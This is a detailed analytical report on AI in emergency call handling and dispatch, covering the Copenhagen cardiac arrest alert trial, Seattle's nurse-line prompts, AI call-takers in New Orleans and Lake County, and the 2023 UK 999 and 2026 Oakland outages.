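Blomberg and colleagues also give a larger figure of 54 missed arrests, which includes 32 that call-takers missed in the group without alerts. The 54 are a fair estimate of how many more arrests the program could have helped call-takers recognize if it had shown all its alerts, but only the other 22 were missed because call-takers did not act on an alert on their screens.

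Full compliance would have used more ambulances. The program gave 4,283 false alerts across both groups, and 1,519 of those calls had received less than the full cardiac arrest response. Sending the full response to those 1,519 calls would have increased the number of ambulances travelling with lights and sirens by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968, or about 28 extra full responses for each additional arrest recognised. The other 2,764 calls with false alerts got the full response anyway, presumably because the patient was seriously ill in some other way.

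Whether 28 responses are too many for finding one more arrest depends on how many ambulances the city has available. The number seems acceptable when crews are standing by. On a night when every ambulance is out, a false alert can take the nearest crew from someone else who needs it. The 2.7% increase is an average, so it is a poor guide to such a night.

It is less clear that call-takers decided to ignore the alerts. Blomberg and colleagues believe that call-takers did not comply, and regret not training them more. This fits the timing, since call-takers recognised an arrest on average 20 seconds after an alert appeared and 22 seconds after a suppressed alert would have appeared. But they may also have missed the message while typing, or seen it and waited until they had confirmed the arrest with the caller. Each cause needs a different remedy, and training call-takers to trust the alerts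 would not help those who had not seen the message.

Another possibility is that the alerts had already taught call-takers to listen more carefully on every call, which would have improved the comparison group's results too. Blomberg and colleagues mention this as a weakness. The effect was probably not large, since call-takers recognised 77.5% of cardiac arrests overall during the trial, close to the 75% reported for Copenhagen elsewhere.

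### When no alert appeared

Copenhagen received 226,130 emergency calls during the trial, but the program processed only 74.7%. The servers were too small and went down repeatedly, so about 57,000 calls went through without analysis. Blomberg and colleagues report that the downtime was spread randomly across times of day, call-takers, and calls with and without arrests, and did not affect the randomization. They extended the trial to make up for the unanalyzed calls.

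Call-takers could not tell whether the program was running unless an alert appeared. A screen without an alert could mean that the program had found no signs of cardiac arrest, that the trial had suppressed the alert, or that the server was down.

If arrests were as common in the unprocessed calls as in the rest, about 375 happened while the program was down, and it would have flagged about 320 of these. That is nearly twice the 166 arrests it missed while working, so the undersized servers prevented more detections than the program's errors did.

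The absence of an alert gave call-takers very little reason to think a call was not a cardiac arrest. About one in 150 of all calls was an arrest. Among calls without an alert, the rate would have been about one in 1,000 with the program running and every alert displayed. Including downtime raises it to about one in 400. During the trial, when half the alerts were also hidden, it was about one in 220.

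A small indicator showing the time of the program's last successful check would have let call-takers tell downtime from the other two possibilities. It need not have spoiled the trial, because call-takers who knew the program was running still would not have known whether it had flagged the call.

The outages probably did little harm because call-takers worked in much the same way with or without the alerts, which is also why the alerts did little good. If a more accurate program had been used, call-takers might have learned to depend on it, and losing it without notice on a quarter of calls would then have been much more dangerous.

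The trial analysed only arrests that the program had flagged, so it can't show how call-takers behave when a working program misses an arrest, or how dangerous that is. They might take the lack of an alert as reassurance. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) describes a 2023 analysis by Blomberg and colleagues of the calls that the program got wrong. Missed arrests often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing, or language barriers. Kirby and colleagues found that misreported breathing also misleads people, so the program and the call-taker are likely to miss some of the same patients.

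### Later studies of arrest detection

No later randomized trial has shown that arrest alerts improve recognition. Lee and colleagues searched for research published between January 2021 and August 2026 and included 18 studies of AI in medical call-taking and dispatch. Only two were randomized trials, one of them the Copenhagen trial. Eleven developed a model and tested it on past data, but none of these tested it on independent data from elsewhere.

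The other trial, by Spangler and colleagues, tested a program that assessed patients' risk to help staff decide who should get an ambulance first when there were too few for everyone waiting. Staff set the right priority in 68.3% of cases with the program and 62.5% without it (P = .047). Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias, so the result is encouraging but tentative. It may also be easier for advice to help with this decision, because ranking patients who are already waiting doesn't interrupt a conversation with a caller.

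Studies of detection alone continue to favour the software. Byrsell and colleagues, whose work Lee and colleagues also summarise, tested a system that recognised 86% of arrests, at a median of 72 seconds into the call compared with 94 seconds for call-takers. This resembles Copenhagen's result for detection, leaving aside what call-takers do with the alert. *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings*, another review, also found few prospective studies of AI in dispatch.

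A Canadian team plans to test the whole process in several emergency centres. The Ottawa Hospital's *Can AI help 9-1-1 telecommunicators save lives by detecting more cardiac arrests?* describes a program that searches for phrases such as "making strange sounds". It will show the call-taker how likely an arrest is and why. A call-taker who sees the phrase behind the estimate can ask about it directly, which was not possible with Copenhagen's message.

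The Canadian centres will alternate between periods with and without the AI, so call-takers should know when they are supposed to have its help, but they will still need to know when it has failed. One drawback of this design is that staff may listen harder for arrests during the AI periods because they know about the study. The team will measure recognition of arrests, trust, use of the advice, CPR and survival. Its leader, Christian Vaillancourt, estimates from early testing that the approach could improve survival by about five per cent and save 2,000 lives a year across Canada. Copenhagen's program also did well before call-takers had to act on it, which is a good reason to wait for the Canadian results.

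AI may help more with CPR instruction, the step after recognizing a cardiac arrest. UC San Diego's *AI Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* reports a study that compared AI-generated CPR instructions with those dispatchers had given in 12 real calls. The AI did better, but the study did not test its instructions on callers. Some cities, including Seattle, already use AI on medical calls without waiting for trials.

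### Choosing ambulances by hand in Israel

When Copenhagen's call-takers received advice about a patient, they could ask questions about that patient. Dispatchers at Magen David Adom, Israel's national ambulance service, instead receive advice about which vehicle to send. The service introduced an automatic assignment system in 2018, and dispatchers can use it or assign vehicles themselves.

*Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026), a study from Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, found that dispatchers relied on an assignment system of this kind for simple events but made more choices by hand as events became more complex, even though services often buy such systems to help with difficult events. Moshe (2022), in *Emergency Vehicle Dispatchers’ use of an Automatic Assignment System*, describes what appears to be an earlier stage of the same research, based on records of real assignments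 at Magen David Adom.

The finding shows that use fell, but the size of the drop matters at least as much. A drop from 95% to 90% would mean that dispatchers still relied on the system nearly always, while a drop from 80% to 20% would mean that it played little part in the events for which the service most needed help.

*Between Compliance and Complexity* concludes that transparency and trust are critical to making such a system work. Distrust is a plausible reason for choosing by hand, but assignment records don't show why dispatchers did so, and several other explanations fit the same pattern.

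Dispatchers may have information that the system lacks. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026), a field study of staff who send specialist medical teams, treats whether a patient would benefit and whether the service can help at that place and time as separate questions, though staff consider them together in practice. They anticipate that a team may become free sooner than expected, and consider how sending one team now affects which patient they could help next. If a program compares only the vehicles that are free at that moment, a dispatcher who waits two minutes for a better-placed crew is using such information, regardless of their opinion of the software.

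The system may also be unable to handle some complex events. A crash with six casualties might need several kinds of vehicle, or a supervisor might take over the assignment. Dispatchers would then be choosing manually because of the software's limits or the centre's rules. The cause could also run the other way if researchers measure complexity by the number of vehicles sent, because a dispatcher who works by hand and sends an extra ambulance makes the event look more complex.

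These explanations lead to different predictions. If dispatchers have better information than the system, their manual choices should bring a suitable crew sooner than its proposals would have in similar events. If they distrust the software, they should use it less after it makes a visible mistake, even for simple events. If the software has limits, use should drop sharply for particular kinds of event and hardly at all for others. Measuring complexity only from what the dispatcher knew before the assignment would deal with reverse causation. A centre could also ask for a one-word reason whenever someone bypasses the system, although hurried staff may pick the quickest one.

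Whatever their reasons, dispatchers who choose by hand in difficult events stay in practice for an outage. Pressing them to accept more automated proposals might make ordinary shifts more efficient but leave dispatchers less prepared for a failure.

### The case against letting people overrule the system

If a program makes better decisions than the person who can overrule it, that person will on average make the results worse. Even a correct decision takes longer when someone has to approve it. This argument becomes stronger as automation becomes more reliable. In laboratory experiments, people with an aid have often done worse than the aid alone.

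In Copenhagen, the program detected more cardiac arrests than the call-takers and detected them sooner, but most of this advantage disappeared because the call-takers were free to ignore its alerts. Automatically sending the full response after every alert would have reached the 22 patients whose arrests the call-takers never recognised.

Discretion also leads to uneven treatment. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Study reveals major differences in emergency dispatch of community first responders*, reports that dispatchers in the Capital Region of Denmark alerted nearby volunteers in only 57% of eligible cardiac arrests. The region has since made changes to increase consistency. Two months after Hildebrandt's report, the European Society of Cardiology (2026) announced that volunteer responders had not improved 30-day survival in a randomized trial. Automatic alerts would therefore have removed the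 variation between dispatchers, but they might not have saved more lives.

The usual reply is that people are needed for rare and complex events. A program's average accuracy depends mostly on common events, so a program with a high average can still fail when a caller speaks little Danish or an ambulance is on the wrong side of a closed bridge. The average also applies only when the program is running and has correct data. Copenhagen's program did not analyse a quarter of calls, and London's computer had false information about its vehicles in 1992.

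This reply shows that programs fail in unusual events, but not that people do better. The Israeli dispatchers chose by hand more often when events were complex, but that preference is not evidence that their choices were right. Complex events make the decision harder for dispatchers too.

Whether overruling a program helps patients depends on how well dispatchers can tell when it is wrong. In an invented example, a program proposes the best ambulance in 950 of 1,000 events. Dispatchers overrule it in 100 events and choose the best ambulance themselves 80% of the time. If they overrule at random, about five of those 100 proposals were wrong. They correct four but replace 19 good proposals with worse choices, so 15 more patients get a worse ambulance than if the dispatchers had accepted every proposal. If they recognize errors well enough that 40 of the 100 proposals were wrong, they correct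 32 and replace 12 good ones with worse choices, so 20 more patients get the best ambulance.

Letting dispatchers overrule the program helps if, in the events where they step in, the program is wrong more often than they would be. In the example, this means the program must be wrong in more than 20% of those events. The benefit therefore depends on how well dispatchers choose when to intervene, which depends on the information they have. The program's 95% accuracy over all events does not settle the question, and neither does the dispatcher's experience.

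A centre can also limit call-takers' veto without removing it entirely. If Copenhagen had sent the first ambulance automatically after an alert, call-takers would have lost only the power to hold it back. They could still have treated a call as an arrest when no alert appeared, and a supervisor could have suspended automatic dispatch on a night when crews were scarce. Automatic dispatch would not have got the caller to start CPR, however. The call-taker would still have had to believe that the patient's heart had stopped and persuade the caller to begin compressions.

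Lee and colleagues recommend that dispatchers keep the final decision and the authority to override the AI, with fallback procedures for incomplete audio, interruptions and low-confidence predictions. They also want centres to record the AI's output, every override and the final decision. Centres could then compare these records with what crews find at the scene to count how many overrides corrected an error and how many caused one.

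## AI on live calls in Seattle, New Orleans and Lake County

In Seattle, an AI program analyses every 911 medical call and advises the dispatcher to transfer some callers to a nurse rather than send an ambulance at once. In New Orleans and in Lake County, Indiana, AI talks to some callers itself, so a call can end without any operator hearing it. What happens when the AI stops working is the biggest gap in public knowledge about all three systems.

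| | Seattle | New Orleans | Lake County |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Prompts dispatchers to transfer some medical callers to a nurse line | Asks some callers whether they are reporting a crash the centre already knows about | Answers non-emergency calls |
| Who can overrule it | The dispatcher | The caller, with any answer except "yes" | Unconfirmed |
| How a caller reaches a person | A dispatcher is already on the line | By giving any other answer and waiting in the queue | By transfer to an operator; what triggers it is unconfirmed |
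| If the AI stops | Dispatchers can work without prompts; whether they would know is unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| What has been measured | A 32% rise in transfers, but no effects on patients | Officials say it helps reduce delays; figures are unconfirmed | More than 35,000 calls handled; errors are unconfirmed |

### Seattle's nurse line prompts

Seattle Fire Department dispatchers question medical callers and decide what help to send. They use software from Corti, the Danish company whose program Copenhagen had tried for detecting cardiac arrests. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, a Seattle Times investigation, reports that a 2019 agreement gave Corti access to real calls to train its program. The department's staff could review only a small share of completed calls, so the department first used the AI to check them. In December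 2023 it began using the AI during calls. When the program classifies a caller as suitable for the nurse line, a message appears on the dispatcher's screen.

Fire Chief Harold Scoggins told the city council that the program bases its messages on the caller's words, pace and tone. Tone is a questionable guide to urgency, as Franke and colleagues warned. A patient may need urgent help even when the caller sounds calm.

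The nurse line is older than the prompts. When Seattle Fire Department (2022) announced the line, it expected to transfer 8,000 to 10,000 calls a year. The nurses work at a call centre in Texas for the parent company of American Medical Response (AMR), Seattle's ambulance contractor. They can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment or order an ambulance. Firehouse's *Seattle 9-1-1 Callers Sometimes Get Uber, Not Ambulance* reports that they sometimes order a ride-share car instead.

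The nurses order an ambulance for most of the patients they triage, more than 4,600 in one year according to EMS1, a trade news site. A transfer therefore often delays an ambulance instead of replacing it. The delay has had no fixed limit since 2022, when the fire department exempted ambulances ordered by nurses from the one-hour arrival requirement in AMR's contract, which carried financial penalties for lateness.

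That year Pamela Hogan, 71, waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after a dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line. She called 911 back several times. She died without receiving care, according to a lawsuit by her estate, which AMR settled in the summer of 2026. The AI played no part, because the prompts began more than a year later. But her case shows how badly a transfer can go, and that a caller who reaches a person again may still not get the decision changed.

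Copenhagen's results are a poor guide to the risk in Seattle, where a false prompt can keep an ambulance from someone who needs one. A false alert in Copenhagen could send an ambulance to someone who did not need it.

### Whether a prompt steers the decision

Chris Lombard, an assistant fire chief, told Beekman that the dispatcher "still has the ultimate authority" and that the department does not penalise anyone for ignoring a prompt. Corti likewise described its role as supporting dispatchers. Emily Brice of Northwest Health Law Advocates, a non-profit, thought it was important not to penalise dispatchers, because incentives to agree with the AI could erode human judgement.

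So dispatchers have formal authority over the transfer. But the department introduced the prompts to change what dispatchers do, by helping them identify calls for the nurse line more consistently, and transfers rose. In a 2024 Corti news release, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the technology with a 50% increase. In May 2026 the department corrected the figure to 32%.

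After a 32% increase, about one in four transfers would not have happened at the earlier rate. The prompts may not have caused all of these extra transfers. The nurse line was less than two years old when the prompts began, and dispatchers may have been growing more used to it anyway. Scoggins also described a rapidly rising call load, which would increase transfers even if dispatchers transferred the same share of callers.

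A trial like Copenhagen's could separate the effect of the prompts from these other causes. Suppose Seattle hid half of its prompts at random, and dispatchers transferred 400 of 1,000 callers when the prompt was hidden and 550 of 1,000 when it was visible. Dispatchers would have refused 450 of the visible prompts, so they would clearly be free to refuse them, but the prompts would still have led them to transfer about 150 more callers.

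Steering may be a good thing. A Corti spokesperson said the increase in transfers was in line with the department's protocols, which suggests that dispatchers had previously been sending ambulances to people who qualified for the nurse line. On a busy night, a crew that is not treating a minor complaint can reach a cardiac arrest sooner. The nurse also assesses the patient a second time, and a patient who turns out to be seriously ill can still get an ambulance.

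The department would need to know what happened to the people it transferred to judge whether the extra transfers help patients overall, but it does not track how long they wait for ambulances ordered by nurses. Scoggins told the council that such calls "are now out of our system". A dispatcher who follows a wrong prompt may therefore never learn that it was wrong, unless the patient calls back and reaches the same person. Unlike the pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's experiment, who could see how the aircraft responded to their decisions and could reverse those decisions, Seattle's dispatchers do not see what happens to the patient after the transfer.

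As the department describes them, the prompts also suggest only the nurse line, never an ambulance for a caller the dispatcher is about to transfer. Even if dispatchers refuse most of the bad prompts, each one they accept moves a patient towards the slower response. If the program also flagged doubtful transfers, dispatchers would have a reason to reconsider those too.

Sayre said in a 2025 presentation that even with the prompts, dispatchers continued to use the nurse line at different rates. This is some evidence that they have not handed the decision to the program. It also means that the department did not achieve the consistency it wanted, and a caller's chance of getting an ambulance straight away still depends partly on who answers. Sayre nonetheless said that the department had "validated that this AI system can work" and proposed using it on more serious calls. An increase in transfers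 shows that the prompts can affect dispatchers' decisions, but not that the decisions are safe.

### The 2019 warning about bias

Four years before the prompts began, a Seattle city technology officer sent the fire department a memo warning about the risks of AI on medical calls. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), a reprint of a Seattle Times story, reports that she knew of research showing that AI could perpetuate or worsen bias and worried about its effect on life-or-death decisions. She recommended several precautions, including a plan to share details with the public. FireRescue1 reports that the memo named accents, disabilities and race as possible sources of bias, and that the department had not addressed it when it began using AI on live calls.

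The program could be biased against callers with strong accents or speech disabilities. If it misrecognises accented words, it may miss the symptom that should have kept the caller off the nurse line. If it also uses pace and tone, a speech disability could change its estimate even when it gets every word right. A dispatcher who understands the caller can correct either mistake, but one who also struggles with the accent would have little independent evidence to check the program against when it is most likely to be wrong.

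Suppose that 900 of 1,000 callers speak in a way the program handles well, and that it wrongly suggests a transfer for 2% of them. For the other 100 callers, it does so 10% of the time. That makes 28 wrong prompts, an overall error rate of 2.8%. Because this is close to 2%, a department that looked only at the overall rate would miss that the error rate is five times as high for the smaller group.

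The memo warned about what could happen and is not evidence that Seattle's prompts have treated any group worse. It is unconfirmed whether the department has tested the prompts for differences between groups. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Beekman that she had no idea how the department had taken such bias into account. The department uses Corti's AI to check completed calls, but this would be a weak substitute for a test, because a program that mishears a caller during the call may well mishear the recording too.

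### Disclosure and the council's questions

The fire department confirmed in late May 2026 that it was using live prompts, two months after the Seattle Times began asking, and the newspaper published its findings on 14 June. Until then, the department had not told callers about the AI or put it through a public review. A city ordinance requires reviews of certain surveillance technologies, but the city had not assessed the prompts under it. The department was paying Corti about $260,000 a year but had no figures to share on whether the AI improved or worsened outcomes for callers.

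Lombard said the department would be open about its use of AI from then on. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), dated 31 August, describes in detail a trial of a different Corti product, an app that transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients. Crews tell patients about the app beforehand, and patients can refuse it. The crew's own notes remain the authoritative record, and a crew member corrects the transcript before the AI extracts medical information from it.

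These safeguards give the crew something independent to compare with the AI's output and a moment to compare them. A dispatcher with a worried caller on the line has much less time. Callers also have no obvious alternative to 911, so asking for their consent at the start of every emergency call would be a poor solution. The department could still publish a notice and its test results without delaying anyone.

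In September, the council's public safety committee questioned fire officials about the prompts and the nurse line. Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that Scoggins again stressed that the dispatcher makes the decision. Councilmember Rob Saka approved of keeping people in the loop. The committee's chair, Bob Kettle, wanted the city to track waits for ambulances ordered by nurses and to consider limiting those waits, as some other cities with nurse lines do.

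KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) reports that Scoggins acknowledged the gap in oversight. He told the council that the department could try to negotiate changes with AMR, but AMR had signed a new five-year contract the year before and would have to agree. Officials said that the University of Washington was evaluating the AI program but did not immediately give details. By November, some experts wanted the department to suspend the AI until it had completed a public evaluation.

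Kettle's proposal would probably protect patients more than another assurance about the dispatcher's authority. It would limit the harm from a wrong transfer whether the program or the dispatcher made the mistake. It would also supply some of the data needed to judge the prompts. Beekman describes no patient harmed by a prompt, but such a case would be hard to find because nobody at the city tracks the waits.

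If the program stopped altogether, dispatchers could keep using the department's protocols, as they did before December 2023. They might transfer fewer callers, which would increase demand for ambulances. For the individual caller, a missing prompt is less dangerous than a missing cardiac arrest alert, because a dispatcher who gets no prompt is more likely to send the faster response. A fault that produced too many prompts would be worse, because dispatchers might assume the extra prompts reflected a run of minor complaints, and the program would seem to be working well.

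### New Orleans and the known crash

TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) reports that the AI in New Orleans screens some duplicate calls about vehicle crashes when no human call-taker is available. Headlines such as CBN News' *Major US City Becomes First in Country to Hand 911 Calls Over* (2026) suggested a much larger role, in which AI had taken over the city's emergency line.

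A crash on a busy road can bring in dozens of calls, while people with other emergencies wait in the same queue. In *New Orleans becomes first major US city to use AI* (Cruz, 2026), the district's director, Karl Fasold, said the centre would mainly use the AI when every call-taker was busy and the caller was within about 200 metres of a crash that someone had already reported. He did not specify any other uses in that account.

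A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers about 12.5 hectares, or 31 acres. In a city, this area can include several streets and hundreds of homes, so location alone is weak evidence that a caller is reporting the crash. The AI therefore asks callers whether they are reporting it, and any answer except "yes" returns them to the queue for a person.

This safeguard should work for a man with chest pains in a house near the crash, because he will say no. It should also protect callers who stay silent, do not understand the question or start describing something else. The default is sensible because the AI needs a clear answer before it can let someone go, and a misunderstanding usually leads to a longer wait.

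The safeguard is weaker when a caller wrongly says "yes". Suppose two cars collide at a junction at 14:00. Crews clear the road by 14:40, but nobody closes the incident in the computer. At 14:50 a van hits a motorcyclist at the same junction. All call-takers are busy when a witness calls, and the AI asks whether she is reporting the crash there. She knows of only one crash, so she says yes. The AI treats her call as a duplicate, and unless someone else gets through, nobody sends an ambulance to the motorcyclist.

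The AI might have interpreted every word and applied its rule correctly. The error came from an old record. Only the witness could overrule the AI, but she had no way to know about the record, so she couldn't tell that she needed to. A better question would include the time and a description, such as "Are you calling about the two cars that collided at two o'clock?"

A caller who correctly confirms that the crash is the same one may also have urgent news. A driver who was walking around may have collapsed, or a witness may have noticed a child in the back seat. Such a caller might answer "yes, but", and how the system treats that answer is unconfirmed. Asking whether anyone's condition has changed, whether there is a fire, or whether someone is trapped would catch some of these cases and add a few seconds to the call.

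Callers who answer no to the AI's question lose very little time if they keep their place in the queue. If they go to the back, someone reporting a new emergency near a known crash will wait longer than someone reporting the same emergency a kilometre away. Callers could also lose their place if the AI fails mid-conversation. The system needs to detect the silence and return them to the same place in the queue, but whether it does so is unconfirmed.

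Reports also conflict on how long the AI has been in use. Cruz writes that New Orleans deployed it in late July 2026 after testing it on the city's 311 non-emergency line. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), a less reliable secondary source, says that an automated agent has answered some 911 calls since 2023 and that callers were never told. Three years of calls would provide much more evidence about errors than one summer. Officials say the technology helps reduce delays, according to *New Orleans Using AI to Answer 911 Calls* (Scott, 2026). Critics quoted by Cruz warn of deaths but do not point to a case the AI missed.

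The centre could look for missed emergencies by checking each call the AI ended against later incidents at the same place. If an ambulance went to that junction for a second crash ten minutes afterwards, someone should listen to the recording. Caller satisfaction surveys would not help much, since the witness in the example would have hung up satisfied.

### Handing a call from AI to a person

Lake County's AI call-taker, AVA, has handled more than 35,000 non-emergency calls. Callers may underestimate how serious their problem is, or the problem may get worse during the call. The AI then has to pass the call to an operator.

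Snohomish County, Washington, also uses an assistant called AVA. FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI* describes a woman who rang the non-emergency line during a storm because her husband was stuck in a chair lift between two floors. When she mentioned that he had an underlying health condition, AVA immediately transferred the call to an emergency dispatcher. The centre chose this one call while explaining its new system, so it shows that the handover can work but not how often it does.

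The first step in a handover is to detect the urgency, and here the caller mentioned the clue herself. An experienced call-taker might have asked how the husband was feeling even if the caller had not mentioned his health. An AI that only reacts to what callers volunteer will do worse with people who play down their symptoms.

When a call is urgent, the AI has to stop its routine questions and transfer the caller to a person. The transfer reaches an operator only if one is free, and storms fill the emergency queue as well as the non-emergency line. The transferred call therefore needs at least the priority of a direct 911 call. Callers also need to be told they are being transferred, or they may think the silence means the call has dropped and hang up. A record of the caller's number and location lets an operator ring back if the transfer fails.

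Finally, the operator has to understand the call. Endsley and Kiris's participants had been following the task before they took over, but an operator who joins a call halfway through knows nothing about it. A short summary on the screen can help, but it may also repeat the AI's mistake. "Man stuck in chair lift" sounds like a job for a fire crew, and an operator who reads it first may be slow to ask about his breathing. Asking the caller again where she is and what is wrong takes a few seconds and gives the operator evidence that does not depend on the AI.

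The number of calls handled gives little indication of how safely AVA does this. If one in 100 of the 35,000 calls was urgent and the AI failed to transfer 5% of those, it would have missed about 18 urgent calls. If only one in 1,000 was urgent, the same failure rate would mean about two missed calls. The total would be 35,000 in both cases, and also if the AI had missed a much larger or smaller share of urgent calls.

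Missed emergencies are also hard to find by listening to recordings. With 18 misses among more than 34,000 calls that the AI completed, a random sample of 300 would most likely contain none. Reviewers could search more efficiently by starting with calls from people who needed an ambulance within a day of ringing the non-emergency line. Some of these patients would have become ill only after the call, so a person would still have to judge whether the call contained any sign of an emergency.

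When an AI call-taker fails, its calls return to the control room all at once. In Jefferson County, Colorado, the AI handled up to 40% of administrative calls. At a centre where AI handled that share, an outage would increase the staff's administrative calls by two-thirds, from 60 of every 100 to all 100. If the same staff also answer 911, emergency callers would be affected too. A centre can prepare a recorded message telling non-emergency callers to expect a wait, provided that anyone with an emergency can still get through at once.

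### AI instructions to callers

Once an operator knows what is wrong, someone may have to coach the caller until the crew arrives. The UC San Diego comparison of CPR instructions did not establish whether callers could carry out an AI's directions. Grace and colleagues (2025) studied 25 untrained participants as they followed a ChatGPT call-taker's instructions for controlling bleeding.

An experiment with 25 people can reveal a common problem, such as an instruction that many of them misunderstand, but it cannot rule out a rare one. Even if all 25 did everything correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 11%, by the usual 95% standard. That margin is too wide to justify removing the operator from a treatment that someone must get right within minutes.

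Callers' trust in the AI needs to be interpreted as carefully as dispatchers' trust. An untrained caller has little means of telling a correct instruction from a wrong one given in the same confident voice, so a caller's high trust in the AI is little evidence that its advice is good. An operator listening in could correct the instruction, or notice from the caller's replies that they are applying pressure in the wrong place.

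### Advising an operator or deciding when to involve one

In Seattle the dispatcher hears the call that the program analyzes. If the program suggests the nurse line for a woman who is struggling to finish her sentences, the dispatcher has direct evidence against that suggestion. The main danger is automation bias, especially late in a shift or when few ambulances are free. More time, better feedback and information about the program's weaknesses could strengthen the dispatcher's control.

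None of these would help an operator who never receives the call. In New Orleans, a call-taker may have full authority to send an ambulance to the motorcyclist, but will not know to use it after the AI has ended the witness's call. Managers still control the system as a whole, because they choose which calls the AI may answer and when it must bring in a person. They exercise that control before or after the call, so they depend on testing and on finding the AI's mistakes afterwards.

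An AI that advises operators is not always safer than one that answers callers itself. Suppose an advisory program gives wrong advice on 100 of 1,000 calls and operators catch 60 of the errors, leaving 40. An AI that answers callers under a very narrow rule might make only five errors in 1,000 calls, and would do less harm even if nobody caught any of them. New Orleans' AI, which asks callers near a known crash a question, is closer to the narrow kind, at least as Fasold describes it. Seattle's program covers every medical call, so it has many more chances to be wrong about something serious.

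The comparison changes if either city extends its system. Under Sayre's proposal to use prompts on more serious calls, Seattle would rely more on dispatchers to notice errors, an ability it has not publicly measured. Letting the New Orleans AI screen reports of fires or shootings would weaken its safeguard, because a second shooting near the first is a new emergency and a caller may not be able to tell the two apart.

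When AI answers routine calls, such as duplicate crash reports and noise complaints, a larger share of the calls left to operators are difficult. This may suit a short-staffed centre, but it removes some of the easy calls that new call-takers learn on and experienced ones use to recover. Operators would also be most out of practice at routine calls, which are the ones that would come back to them in an outage.

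## Britain's 999 failure in 2023 and Oakland's dispatch outage in 2026

No known evidence links AI to Britain's 999 failure of June 2023 or to the outage at Oakland's police dispatch centre in October 2026. In both cases, the systems that the operators' tools relied on stopped working. AI transcription and translation depend on the same kinds of phone lines, networks and servers, so the two failures show what operators can still do when these stop working.

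### How Britain lost its 999 service

The telecoms company BT answers every 999 call in the United Kingdom. Its call handlers ask which service the caller needs, then transfer the call, with the caller's number and location, to one of 144 police, ambulance, fire and coastguard control rooms. On Sunday 25 June 2023, BT's call handling failed nationwide for the first time since the 999 service began in 1937.

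Ofcom, the communications regulator, issued its decision on the failure in July 2024. Ofcom's *BT fined £17.5m for 999 call-handling failures* (2024) divides the day into three phases.

| Time | What went wrong | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 06:24–07:33 | Handlers' workstations restarted or logged them out, and calls dropped during transfer | Control rooms rang back callers who had lost their connection |
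| 07:33–08:50 | The first switch to the standby failed, and no 999 calls got through | Callers could try other numbers, if they knew any |
| 08:50–16:56 | The standby struggled with demand and supplied no locations | Control rooms could ask callers where they were |

The original fault was a configuration error in a server file, which made a handler's workstation restart as soon as a call came in. BT could not find the cause and tried to move all calls to its standby system, but the team made a mistake. Ofcom blamed the mistake on poorly documented instructions and a team that did not know the process well.

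Nearly 14,000 call attempts from 12,392 callers failed during the day. Earlier counts were lower. BT Group's review, published within days, counted 11,470 unsuccessful calls. The *Post-Incident Review into disruption of the Public Emergency Call Service* by DSIT, the government department responsible for telecoms, counted 9,641 callers. BT rang people back and gave the police the details of those it could not reach. The emergency services have not confirmed any serious harm.

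The failure also cut off text relay, which people with hearing or speech difficulties use to make calls of any kind. Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million for its poor preparation, having reduced the penalty by 30% from £25 million because BT admitted liability and settled.

### Who could order the switch, and what they knew

BT's call handlers noticed the fault first, at 06:24. The network management team heard about it at 06:40 and BT raised an internal incident at 07:02, but its technical specialists did not meet on a conference call until 07:20, five minutes before BT decided to switch. Most of the delay therefore came from alerting people who could act on the problem. It is unconfirmed which post had the authority to order the switch, or whether a handler or shift supervisor could have ordered it sooner.

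At 07:25 the specialists knew that a growing number of calls were failing, but not why. BT ran the service on three groups of servers, each large enough to carry every 999 call in the country, and only one group was faulty. The specialists had the authority to take that group out of service and continue on the other two, but no alarm had gone off and they did not know which group it was.

According to Ofcom, they also had no adequate procedure for judging how serious the fault was. A team can't compare the risk of switching with the harm of waiting unless it knows what share of calls is failing. Suppose one call in five is failing, a repair will take three hours, and switching has a one in four chance of going wrong and stopping every call for 80 minutes. Waiting would lose as many calls as a total outage of 36 minutes, while switching would lose, on average, as many as one of 20 minutes.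 If only one call in ten were failing, waiting would lose as many as an 18-minute outage and would be slightly better.

BT realised at 07:46 that the switch had failed. It then put one of the three original server groups back into service, which turned out to be the faulty one. The standby had been ready all along, but BT did not move landline calls to it until 08:37 and mobile calls until 08:50.

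BT did not email the control rooms until 08:01, 97 minutes after the first dropped calls, and the government had already heard from third parties that something was wrong. During the total outage, control rooms saw a sharp drop in calls, which worried them. They could not reconnect the callers, and the public had no consistent advice on what to do. Some emergency services suggested the non-emergency numbers 101 and 111, but this did not work everywhere in the country, and the fire service and coastguard had no alternative number.

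### Oakland, October 2026

At about 8:30 pm on Wednesday 21 October 2026, the Oakland Police Department dispatchers' CAD system froze and displayed an error message. Police1's *Calif. dispatch center forced to reroute calls amid technical issues* (2026) reports that the centre also lost all its phone lines and its internet connection. Calls stopped arriving. *911 System Goes Down In Oakland For Unknown Reasons* (Barmann, 2026) reports that about 75 minutes passed before they began going to the Alameda County Sheriff's Office.

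The police moved dispatchers to the sheriff's centre and the city's fire dispatch centre. KTVU's *911 down in Oakland; emergency calls routed to Alameda County* (2026) reports that both centres took calls. Officers responded only to Priority One calls, the most urgent. The same fault affected the city's 311 line for non-emergency requests, so the city told people with major flooding or infrastructure emergencies to ring 911. This sent more calls to centres already handling another centre's calls.

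Damage to fibre-optic and copper lines caused the outage, according to KTVU's *Oakland 911 disruption* (2026), and police were investigating whether the damage was a crime. Damaged lines would explain why the phones, internet and CAD all failed together. Oakland had replaced its dispatch system in 2024, its first upgrade in 20 years, but new software cannot prevent an outage caused by damaged lines.

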